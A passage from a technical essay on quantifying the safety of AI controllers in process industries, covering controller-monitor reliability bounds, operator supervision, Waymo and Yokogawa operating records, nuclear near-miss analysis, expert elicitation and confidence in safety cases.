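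They also consider an assessor who has only confidence bounds. She can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If she is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that pB is, she can be 85% sure that the joint failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

For a controller that works continuously and a monitor that checks it, the rate of undetected dangerous failures is at most

M + F × P

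F is the controller's dangerous failure rate, P is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. The controller can be a neural network because the formula needs only its failure rate. The monitor has to be simple enough that it may be perfect, which rules out a neural network because a trained network almost certainly makes some errors. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) restricts the product bound in the same way, to cases where one channel is simple enough that it may be perfect.

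Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for well-verified software. With a network that fails once in ten years, the lowest value gives exactly 1 in 100,000 per year before adding M. The formula also leaves out hardware faults. If the platform's trip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hardware failure on demand and a 1 in 1,000 chance of an imperfect design, its effective PFD is about 2 in 1,000. The original calculation then gives 2 ruptures in 100,000 years, even if the operator performs as assumed.

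A monitor that works perfectly can still check the wrong property. On an American Airlines flight in 1997, a monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft was stalling and really was rolling that fast. The monitor, working as designed, triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby therefore recommend taking the monitored properties directly from the safety case and weighing the danger of unnecessary interventions. A false trip on the platform mainly interrupts production, but on a rig that has to hold its position, a false handover to an inferior controller could cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

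### The operator as a layer

The calculation for the platform also relies on an operator who has little to do until several things have gone wrong. In the research that Markussen and colleagues review, people who supervise automation become less alert and tend to assume that everything is fine or that the system is right. When the automation fails, they may not know the current state of the process and suddenly face a heavy workload. The more capable and reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operator is to take control in a critical situation. The risk reduction factor of 10 is therefore a maximum, and the company has to justify claiming it.

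Adelard thinks the most realistic arrangement for nuclear plants is for a person to approve all of the AI's decisions, or the key ones. That does not suit a network that adjusts valves continuously. The platform's operator can only supervise the network, with a few minutes to intervene.

Operators also need information that does not come through the AI or the equipment it shares with other systems, such as a reading from a separate pressure gauge or a calculation by a tool without AI. DNV considers a deep understanding of the process far more useful in most cases than an understanding of how the AI works, because knowing the process lets an operator see from raw measurements that something is wrong. An explanation from the AI may make problems harder to notice. DNV warns that the fluent language of large language models can make a poor plan convincing.

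In the example, the operator has to act only when the network and the trip have both failed, which happens about once in 10,000 years, so operating records cannot be used to estimate how often operators succeed. Drills give a reliable estimate only if the crew is no more alert in a drill than on an ordinary night. If operators actually miss 3 alarms in 10, there would be about 3 ruptures in 100,000 years.

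DNV therefore urges the industry to automate more of its independent barriers, and notes that adding AI may require replacing a manual barrier with an automatic one that has more sensors and more advanced logic. Suppose the company replaces the operator's response with a second automatic trip that has a PFD of 1 in 100. Engineers usually allow for common causes by assuming that a fixed share of one layer's failures also disables the other. With a share of 5%, the frequency of ruptures is

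0.1 × 0.001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000006 per year

This is 6 in a million, compared with 1 in a million if the two trips were fully independent. Most of the remaining risk comes from the assumed 5%, so giving the second trip its own sensor and valve would reduce the risk more than making that trip more reliable.

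## Operating records, near misses and accidents

The calculation for the platform's protective layers depends on how often the pressure reaches the trip while the network is in control, and on whether the trip can handle the situations that the network creates. Companies that already use AI to run a process could supply evidence on both points, but they have published little so far.

### Where AI controls a process and where it advises

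One of the best-documented cases comes from a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. Conventional controllers could not keep the column's liquid level steady while making good use of waste heat, so operators set two valves by hand.

In January 2022, an AI component began controlling the valves on an industrial column. The automation company Yokogawa had developed it by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest reward. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the program first trained on a simulated plant. Operators then typed its suggested valve settings into the control system themselves before it was allowed to control the real column. It ran for 35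 days and, after a maintenance stop, for most of another year. Yokogawa (2023) then announced that ENEOS had formally adopted it. The two companies report no problems, good product quality and 40% less steam than under manual control. These are their own claims, and Yokogawa had started selling the technology a month before the announcement.

The plant has separate safety instrumentation, and its staff can switch the AI off and return to normal control. Google adopted a similar arrangement in 2018 for cooling some of its data centres, where a failure would mainly put computers at risk. It gave a trained system direct control of the cooling and had a conventional controller check each command against fixed limits.

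Driverless haul trucks have worked in open-pit mines since 2008. They largely follow surveyed routes by satellite positioning, under rules that people programmed. Their record is therefore evidence about conventional automation more than about trained models.

In nuclear power, AI mostly handles documents. *Действующие ядерные реакторы США подключили к ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a report in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, says that nearly all of the 94 operating US reactors had access to AI tools in 2026 and that most had begun to use them. The tools search archives, draft reports for the regulator and look up how other plants solved similar problems. Atomic Canyon makes one of these tools, NIVA, and trained its models on 53 million pages of public documents from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), NIVA combines these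 models with the industry's own operating records and repair procedures. Atomic Canyon's chief executive expects people to keep making decisions about running reactors for the foreseeable future.

Some nuclear AI tools deal more directly with the reactor core. The American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) describes one that forecasts thermal limits for boiling water reactors. 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* reports on US government scientists who think AI could replace people in power plants, but this is an idea, not a deployment.

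Years of using a model only to give advice would not show that it can safely control a process. If a document assistant suggests the wrong procedure and an engineer notices, the plant keeps running normally and its operating record contains no failure.

### What a year at one plant can show

If the column in Yokkaichi had no dangerous failure in the first 35 days (840 hours), the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3/840 per hour, or about one dangerous failure every twelve days. A full year without one lowers the bound to three failures a year, which is still thirty times the rate a company may claim for a control function without a SIL.

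Even these bounds are optimistic, because they treat the hours as independent. The first test took place entirely in winter, and the year that followed provided only one summer of evidence on how the AI performs in hot weather.

It is also unclear which version of the control model was running during which hours. According to Yokogawa's later account, a new version went into use in April 2022, after the maintenance stop, and plant staff were working on further refinements. Yet one benefit listed in the 2023 announcement is that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during maintenance. Both statements may be true if they refer to different stops. An assessor who wanted to count failure-free hours would have to establish which version was running when, because the first 840 hours may not be evidence about the version now running.

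She would also need a definition of failure. The plant's staff want the liquid level to stay within 5% of its target, which is easy to check but measures the quality of control rather than safety. For a safety case, it would be more useful to know how often the level or the pressure came close to triggering the safety instrumentation, but neither account includes that figure.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have the largest operating record of any AI that controls physical equipment. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove their safety. To show that they are no worse than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive the 275 million fatality-free miles mentioned earlier. Measuring their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise needs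 roughly 96 fatal events.

Waymo's driverless cars have nearly covered the first of these distances. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that they had driven 271.3 million miles in five American cities by the end of June 2026.

| Severity of crash | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
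| Any reported injury | about 182 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.011 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 |

The two rates for injury crashes come from Waymo. The remaining figures are calculated from those rates and from the 55 serious crashes that Waymo says it avoided, as Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses, and don't account for uncertainty in the human rates.

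The data measure injury crashes well. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wide because it is based on three events, but even its upper end is less than a sixth of the human rate. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At RAND's benchmark rate, the expected number of deaths over this distance is about three, so a record with no deaths would almost meet the 275-million-mile test. One fatal event would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The benchmark is a poor match, because it covers all American roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets without motorways. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than forty years to reach 8.8 billion miles.

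*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, found that the cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of eleven crash types. A later independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, supports the general picture. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

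For the platform, the sobering part is the scale. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. The upper end of the interval for serious crashes is then about 8 in 10 million per hour, some 700 times the platform's limit for a rupture. If Waymo had had no serious crash at all, the bound would still be about 240 times the limit. (These crashes count whoever caused them, so they are not a measure of how often the AI fails.)

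The table also shows the danger of predicting severe accidents from mild ones. Among human drivers, about 6% of injury crashes involve a serious injury or a death. Applying that share to Waymo's 182 injury crashes gives a prediction of ten serious ones, more than three times the actual number. This error is on the safe side, but the same method could easily underestimate severe accidents at a plant whose neural network handled ordinary disturbances better than any operator and failed badly in a few rare ones.

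### Why a good record can mislead

Engineers can sometimes justify a component by its service history instead of its development process, and they call such a component "proven in use". The argument suits a pressure sensor that a manufacturer has sold unchanged for ten years and that customers return when it breaks. A trained model rarely meets those conditions.

One reason is that developers keep changing it. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few. Its fleet is large enough to allow some check on recent software. The published totals imply that the cumulative number of serious crashes stayed at three between the end of March and the end of June 2026, while human drivers would have had about eight over the 50 million miles driven in that period. That is good evidence for the recent versions, although the newest serious crashes may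 be missing, because Waymo marks a crash as being of unknown severity if it cannot get the police report in time. A single plant has far too few operating hours for even this rough check. Its operator has to argue instead that the new version is no worse than the old, and do extra testing if there is any doubt about that.

Moving a model to a new site also changes its failure rate, and people's experience of the site may not predict how. Up to March 2026, Waymo had 0.57 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.91 in Los Angeles, which is 60% higher. The rate for human drivers was only 19% higher in Los Angeles. San Francisco had by far the highest human rate of the three cities, at 7.25 per million miles, but Waymo's rate there was 0.70, lower than in Los Angeles. Similarly, an operator's knowledge of which wells are hard to control by hand may not predict which wells are hard for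 a network to control.

A new site also starts with almost no evidence about severe events. Waymo (2026) reports no serious crashes in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, and would have expected about 1.2 from human drivers over the same distance. An average human driver would have a 30% chance of having no serious crashes over that distance.

Comparisons depend on what each side reports. People do not tell the police about every crash, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. That reduction is large either way, but if a plant claimed a 10% improvement over its old controller, a change in how carefully staff fill in reports could account for all of it.

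The choice of unit can matter even more. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet owner counts every crash involving any of its vehicles, so the fleet's rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make an ordinary fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics also think Waymo's figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, because its cars are new while the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. Insurance data counter much of this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than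 the average human-driven car over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance.

Empty cars may also distort injury rates, because they have nobody inside to injure. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) finds that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opens have fallen by about as much as injury crashes, and airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard.

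People can also hide an AI's failures by stepping in early. During the 35 days in Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. Suppose the platform's operators switch the network off five times a year, and on one of those five occasions the pressure would otherwise have reached the trip at 80 bar. The trip's log would then show no demands, although the network alone would have caused one a year, ten times the rate the company assumed.

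Such a record is still sound evidence about the network and its operators working together. It stops being valid if the AI's good performance leads the company to cut the number of operators or leads the operators to stop watching closely.

### Incidents without a denominator

It is very hard to find well-documented industrial accidents or near misses to which a trained model contributed. The nearest cases involve conventional automation. In 2014, for example, a driverless haul truck and a manned water cart collided at a mine in Western Australia. The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, because few plants let a trained model control anything dangerous, and companies have little reason to publish near misses.

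Even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate without the total operating time. One incident among ten plants that had each used AI for a year would be a rate of about 1 in 10 plant-years, while one among a thousand such plants would be about 1 in 1,000. Nobody appears to publish the number of hours that trained models spend controlling industrial processes.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it is to add mileage to incident reports afterwards. It divides the number of self-driving car reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, by the miles such cars drove in California, and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents come from several jurisdictions and span more than a decade, while the mileage covers only four years in California. The number of incidents rose very slightly over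 time and the rate per mile fell, though neither trend was statistically significant. Someone who saw only the count could mistake the effect of a larger fleet for an increase in danger.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless vehicles with that of human drivers, which can be done without knowing how far the vehicles drove. It covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the US road safety regulator. Researchers could use the same method to find out whether an unusually large share of incidents at plants with AI involve liquid levels, but not whether those plants have more incidents overall.

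Incident reporting is much less developed for industrial AI than for driverless cars, whose American operators must report even minor contact with another vehicle. The president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety nevertheless considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

### How the US nuclear regulator uses near misses

Core melts are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. The NRC therefore also studies events that could have led to one, through an accident precursor analysis programme that began in 1979.

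US nuclear plant operators must report certain faults and shutdowns to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). For each report that looks serious, analysts mark the equipment that failed as failed in a risk model of the plant. They leave everything else at its usual failure probability, including equipment that worked during the event. They then use the model to calculate the conditional probability that the event would have led to core damage. If a fault was discovered before the equipment was needed, they instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC classes an event as a precursor if the calculated probability or increase is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

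In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the reactor vessel's thick steel lid, down to the thin inner lining. The lining held and nobody was hurt. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated that the damage had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

The same calculation for the platform uses the trip's PFD of 1 in 1,000, an operator who fails 1 time in 10, and one dangerous network failure in ten years.

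| Event | Calculation | Probability that it would have become a rupture |
|---|---|---|
| The network lets the pressure reach 80 bar and the trip works | 0.001 × 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| The same, but the trip fails and the operator stops the plant | 1 × 0.1 | 1 in 10 |
| A test shows that the trip has been broken for half a year, with no demand in that time | 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 200 |

None of these events harms anyone, but the second is a thousand times more likely to lead to a rupture than the first. The method can also estimate a rough accident rate from near misses. Three events of the first kind in thirty years give 3 × 0.0001 / 30, or 1 rupture in 100,000 years. This agrees with the company's original estimate because it uses the same figures for the trip and the operator, so the agreement confirms only how often the network needs the trip.

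One event of the third kind in thirty years gives a rate of about 1 in 6,000 years. A single event is a weak basis for a rate, but it would be a good reason to doubt that the trip's PFD is really 1 in 1,000. The company should not add the two rates. A rupture requires a demand while the trip is broken, and each calculation already includes that combination, so the sum would count it twice.

### What the method would need for AI

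Companies would first have to report events well short of an accident, along with the hours of operation, the version of the network and every time a person took over. They would also have to record the sensor readings and the network's commands in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Studying a network's errors is in one respect easier than studying human error, because an engineer can rerun the same network on the recorded readings and see exactly what it would have done.

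Deciding what counts as a failure is harder. A risk model usually treats a valve as working or broken, whereas a network can be slightly wrong for several minutes and then recover. When an operator intervenes, simulation could estimate the probability that the network would otherwise have caused a demand on the trip. Suppose an operator switches the network off at 76 bar. The company recreates that moment in a simulator, leaves the network in control and runs the simulation 1,000 times with small changes in the inflow and the sensor noise. If the pressure reaches 80 bar in 200 of the runs, the intervention counts as a fifth of a demand on the trip, and its conditional probability of rupture is 0.2 × 0.0001, or 1 in 50,000. The record would then include failures that operators' interventions would otherwise hide, provided that the simulator is accurate in those conditions.

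An analyst would also have to look for causes that affect more than the network. If the network went wrong because a pressure sensor had drifted, and the trip reads the same sensor, the trip's usual PFD no longer applies. The event then has a conditional probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000, or close to 1 if the operator's display also depends on that sensor. A near miss on one platform is also a warning for every other platform with the same network, but other companies don't get that warning if the near miss is kept private.

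Finally, staff or software must identify the reports that matter. Nuclear plants file internal reports on everything from broken office chairs to leaking pipes, and experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting them. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* describes a tool from Idaho National Laboratory that sorts them automatically. If the tool ranks an important leak as unimportant, analysts may never see the precursor. Plants that use such a tool should have people recheck a random sample of the reports it ranks as unimportant. By the 3/n rule, finding no serious mistakes in 3,000 rechecked reports would show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the reports ranked as unimportant are seriously misclassified.

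## Expert judgement and doubt about the argument itself

Nobody has measured several of the figures used in the platform's calculations, including the share of one trip's failures that would also disable a second trip and how many of the network's dangerous states a trip cannot detect. The company has to ask people who know the plant to estimate these figures, and it needs a way to decide whose estimates deserve the most weight. Someone also has to judge whether the safety case as a whole contains a mistake, which matters more as the claimed probability gets smaller.

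### Testing the experts

In structured elicitation, an analyst asks several experts for ranges instead of single figures and combines their answers by a set rule. Cooke's Classical Model, published in 1991, tests the experts first. As Calleo (2026) explains in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, the analyst asks calibration questions to which she knows the answers and the experts do not. On the platform, she might ask how high the pressure rose after a particular valve fault five years ago. For each question, an expert usually gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively.

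If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about 10% of the true answers will fall outside her outer values. Her calibration score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. A second score is higher when her ranges are narrower, and her weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

Two experts might answer 20 questions with equally narrow ranges. Ideally, 2 of the true answers would fall outside each expert's ranges. If 4 fall outside the first expert's ranges and 8 outside the second's, and in both cases the answers are spread evenly above and below the middle value, the first expert scores 0.62 and the second 0.006. The first expert then gets about 100 times as much weight.

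The company then asks both experts for the probability that sand will block the trip's valve on a demand. The first expert says 1 in 100,000 and the second says 1 in 100. A plain average gives about 1 in 200, and Cooke's weights give about 1 in 9,000. Although the second expert did badly, nine tenths of the weighted figure still comes from her, because her estimate is a thousand times higher than the first expert's.

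The calibration score assumes that the questions are independent. If many of them concern the same storm, one surprise can put many true answers outside every expert's ranges. In Calleo's simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although these estimates vary with how the dependence is modelled. If the 20 questions in the example are equivalent to 12 independent ones, the simplest correction raises the two scores to 0.79 and 0.058. The first expert then has about 13 times the weight of the second, and the combined probability rises from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in 1,400.

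Cooke and Goossens compared weighting methods on 45 studies with more than 7,000 expert distributions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of the 45 studies and also beat the best expert alone in 27. However, Cooke and Goossens scored the methods with Cooke's own formula, on the same questions they had used to set the weights.

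A fairer test is to set the weights using all questions but one, then predict the one left out. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) compared Cooke's method with a Bayesian alternative this way. The Bayesian method did better on most questions, but its advantage over equal weights was larger than its advantage over Cooke's weights, so Cooke's weights probably have some value on new questions. However, *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites several studies in which equal weights did about as well as other methods, or only slightly worse.

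These results are little evidence of how well experts estimate the probabilities of rare events, because the calibration questions check only the 5%, 50% and 95% points. An expert can be well calibrated at those points without being able to tell a probability of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million. Even ordinary calibration is hard to measure. The same comparison cites Bolger and Rowe, who consider ten questions too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgements. To check directly whether events that an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 are that rare, an analyst would need thousands of such predictions.

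The company will therefore get better support by asking experts about less extreme quantities. Experts can estimate how often sand disturbs the flow and how long a drifting sensor goes unnoticed, and an engineer can use those estimates to calculate how often the rare combination occurs. The result then depends on the calculation being right.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an accident only on the assumption that the calculation itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show what this means for very small probabilities. The full probability of the event is

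P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | unsound) × P(unsound)

where "sound" means that the argument has no serious flaw. In their example, a report claims that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000. This gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

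The result is just over 1 in a million, a thousand times the claimed figure.

The platform's claim is less extreme, so more doubt about its safety case is acceptable. The table is based on the assumption that the safety case, if sound, shows a rupture probability of exactly 1 in 100,000 per year.

| Chance that the argument is unsound | Yearly chance of rupture if it is | Overall chance of rupture, per 100,000 years |
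|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 101 |

If a rupture were certain whenever the argument was unsound, the formula would be the same as the worst case in conservative Bayesian inference before any tests.

A good operating record removes little of this doubt. If the safety case is unsound and the true rupture rate is 1 in 100 per year, there is still a 74% chance of thirty years without a rupture. Such a record would therefore reduce a 1% doubt about the safety case only to about 0.74%.

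Ord and colleagues use retractions to get a rough idea of how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. Researchers used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than retractions, because somebody has to notice a flaw before a paper is retracted. Biomedical papers are only a loose guide to safety cases, which independent assessors often check more thoroughly. But the company that writes a safety case wants a particular answer, and Ord and colleagues warn that this can bias the choice of model.

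They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. For the separator, the theory is the physics of gases and liquids, which is well established. The model is the simplified description of this vessel, and it may leave out something important. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but neglected the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors include wrong units and software bugs. If the probabilities that the theory, model and calculation are adequate are 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.999, the argument is sound with probability

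0.9999 × 0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989

Most of the 1.1% doubt comes from the model, so a second check of the arithmetic would help much less than an experiment on the vessel.

One objection is that doubt about the argument could just as well mean that the true risk is lower than claimed. Ord and colleagues answer that when a claimed probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher. This answer is convincing for a claim of 1 in a billion, but weaker for a safety case that deliberately uses pessimistic figures, because some of its errors will overstate the risk.

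A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues describe a safety study for a particle accelerator in the United States, which estimated the risk of destroying the Earth at below 2 in a billion per year. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the argument left out a selection effect, which is that people can only observe a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate was below 1 in a trillion. The company therefore has to estimate the risk if its argument is unsound, which Ord and colleagues consider the hardest part of the formula. Unlike the accelerator's operators, it can look at the accident records of older separators, but these include no ruptures caused by a neural network.

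### Relying on one line of evidence

A second argument reduces the doubt if it would still hold when the first one fails. Suppose the platform's argument has a 1 in 100 chance of being unsound, and the vessel would then rupture once in 100 years. This is the case in the table with 11 ruptures per 100,000 years. The company adds a second argument with the same chance of being unsound, and either argument alone, if sound, would be enough to show 1 rupture per 100,000 years. If the two are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 10,000, and the overall figure falls to 1.1 ruptures per 100,000 years.

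But both arguments may use the same list of hazards. If there is a 1 in 500 chance that the list omits something important, the overall figure is about 3 in 100,000, however good the rest of each argument is. This shared doubt corresponds to the probability C in Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels.

A million simulated runs are only one line of evidence because they all use the same simulator. A mathematical proof based on the same model of the separator adds less than it appears to. A mechanical test of the relief valve, or a pressure experiment on a rig, is more likely to remain valid if the model is wrong. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation and setting up a second team to argue that the system is dangerous.

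### Calculating confidence in a safety case

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to use the structure of a safety case to calculate the probability that it is sound. Many use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each claim depends on the claims or evidence linked to it. Assessors supply probabilities for the evidence and for each link, and software calculates the probability of the main safety claim.

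Other methods use Dempster-Shafer theory, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from evidence against a claim. In one version, subjective logic, the assessor divides her opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. An assessor who has seen no tests of the trip can assign everything to uncertainty. If she had to give a single probability, she might say 50%, as might someone with equally strong evidence for and against the claim.

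The rule for combining confidence in separate claims can affect the result more than the evidence does. If a safety case needs 20 claims to be true and the assessor is 99% sure of each, averaging gives 99% confidence in the whole. Multiplying, which assumes the claims are independent, gives 82%. Adding the 1% doubts gives a total doubt of 20%, which leaves 80% confidence, the lowest value possible however the claims depend on each other.

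*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a study for NASA, examined twelve methods. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could and changed them slightly to see whether the results stayed plausible. For nine of the methods, they found a case where the results became implausible. The other three had no worked example that they could test this way.

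One of their tests used a Dempster-Shafer method on an argument that a system's 21 hazards were under control.

| Version of the argument | Belief that the system is safe | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence for every hazard | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Very bad evidence for one hazard | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| The same, with 19 of the other hazards merged into one | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

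In the second version, many good results hide a serious problem. The third describes the same system with the same evidence, but the method now rejects the system because someone listed the hazards differently.

In a Bayesian-network method, doubt about the hazard list had too little effect on the result. When confidence that the list was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90% to 86%. Another method could yield very high trust in a hazard log written and checked by two engineers known to be incompetent, because its questions covered whether they were independent and whether there was information on their competence, but not whether they were competent.

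The evidence for the methods was weak. One team had compared its results with the judgements of 31 students, but used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its method would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway argue that nobody should use the methods' results to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is strong evidence that those results are trustworthy, though they do not claim that the underlying mathematics is wrong. As a first step, they suggest checking whether different assessors get similar results from the same argument.

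### Resolving specific doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, Assurance 2.0, aims for an argument that no credible new information would overturn. The search for specific doubts, which they call defeaters, comes before any calculation. Suppose the company claims in the platform's safety case that the trip detects every dangerous state the network can create. A reviewer objects that rapid pressure swings could crack a weld without reaching the trip's limit. The company could show by testing that the weld withstands such swings, or install a device that detects them. It could also leave the doubt unresolved if it shows that the risk is negligible.

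In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), they add a new way to calculate confidence, for use only after reviewers have judged the argument logically sound. They no longer recommend multiplying confidence or adding doubts as a general rule, because both give very low values for large arguments. The new calculation depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. If these cover separate parts of the problem, the assessor uses a weighted average. If they address the same concern in different ways, as testing and program analysis might, confidence can rise when she combines them. She then multiplies the result by her confidence in the conditions that the step relies on. With 90% confidence in the evidence on individual hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete, this gives

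0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect their method, because reviewers would reject a hazard list with 0.1% confidence, or very bad evidence for one hazard, before calculating anything. This is a reasonable answer to the examples, but it leaves the most important judgement to the reviewers and does not show that different reviewers would find the same defeaters or agree on the numbers.

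They see the calculation as a supplement, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence is worth gathering. They acknowledge that relying on numbers can suppress judgement, as when managers trusted overly precise risk estimates before the Challenger disaster. But words can also mislead, and before the Bay of Pigs invasion decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways.

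*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues at DNV and two Norwegian universities, 2025) labels each claim true, false or uncertain instead of using numbers. An assessor may call a claim true only if the evidence is strong or somebody can reliably control or check the assumption behind it. If the justification for a step is uncertain or false, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the rest of the evidence is.

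Hafver and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The claim is that it finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure up close. The tool does as well as experts who look at the same photographs, but experts may find more cracks in person, so the claim remains uncertain until someone compares the two kinds of inspection. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested their method on real cases. It clearly identifies the missing evidence, but the company cannot use it to work out whether a remaining doubt is closer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, and whether the platform meets its limit depends on that difference.

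### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models have begun to adopt safety cases and face the same difficulty. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) includes an illustrative sketch in which the limit for an event that kills 1,000 or more people is 1 in 10 million per year. The argument in the sketch is that the model is not capable enough to cause such harm, based on tests of its abilities and consultation with experts. If that argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, meeting the limit would require the event's yearly probability to be below 1 in 10,000 even if the argument were unsound.

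The available evidence for AI systems is much less direct than for a pressure vessel. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, note that developers often have no settled right answers to test against, so they use substitutes such as expert consensus. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases that call a model safe because its developer found no problems before release. They argue that in other safety-critical industries the case would also rest on decisions made throughout design and development. Bloomfield and Rushby add that most of the frameworks they examined rely on weak methods, such as having testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and reduce risk by adjusting the model instead of adding an independent safeguard.

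### A target value and reduction as far as practicable

A safety case for an AI component can use two acceptance criteria and argue for each separately. The first is a target value, for example 95% confidence that the component has a dangerous failure less than once in ten years. The second is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

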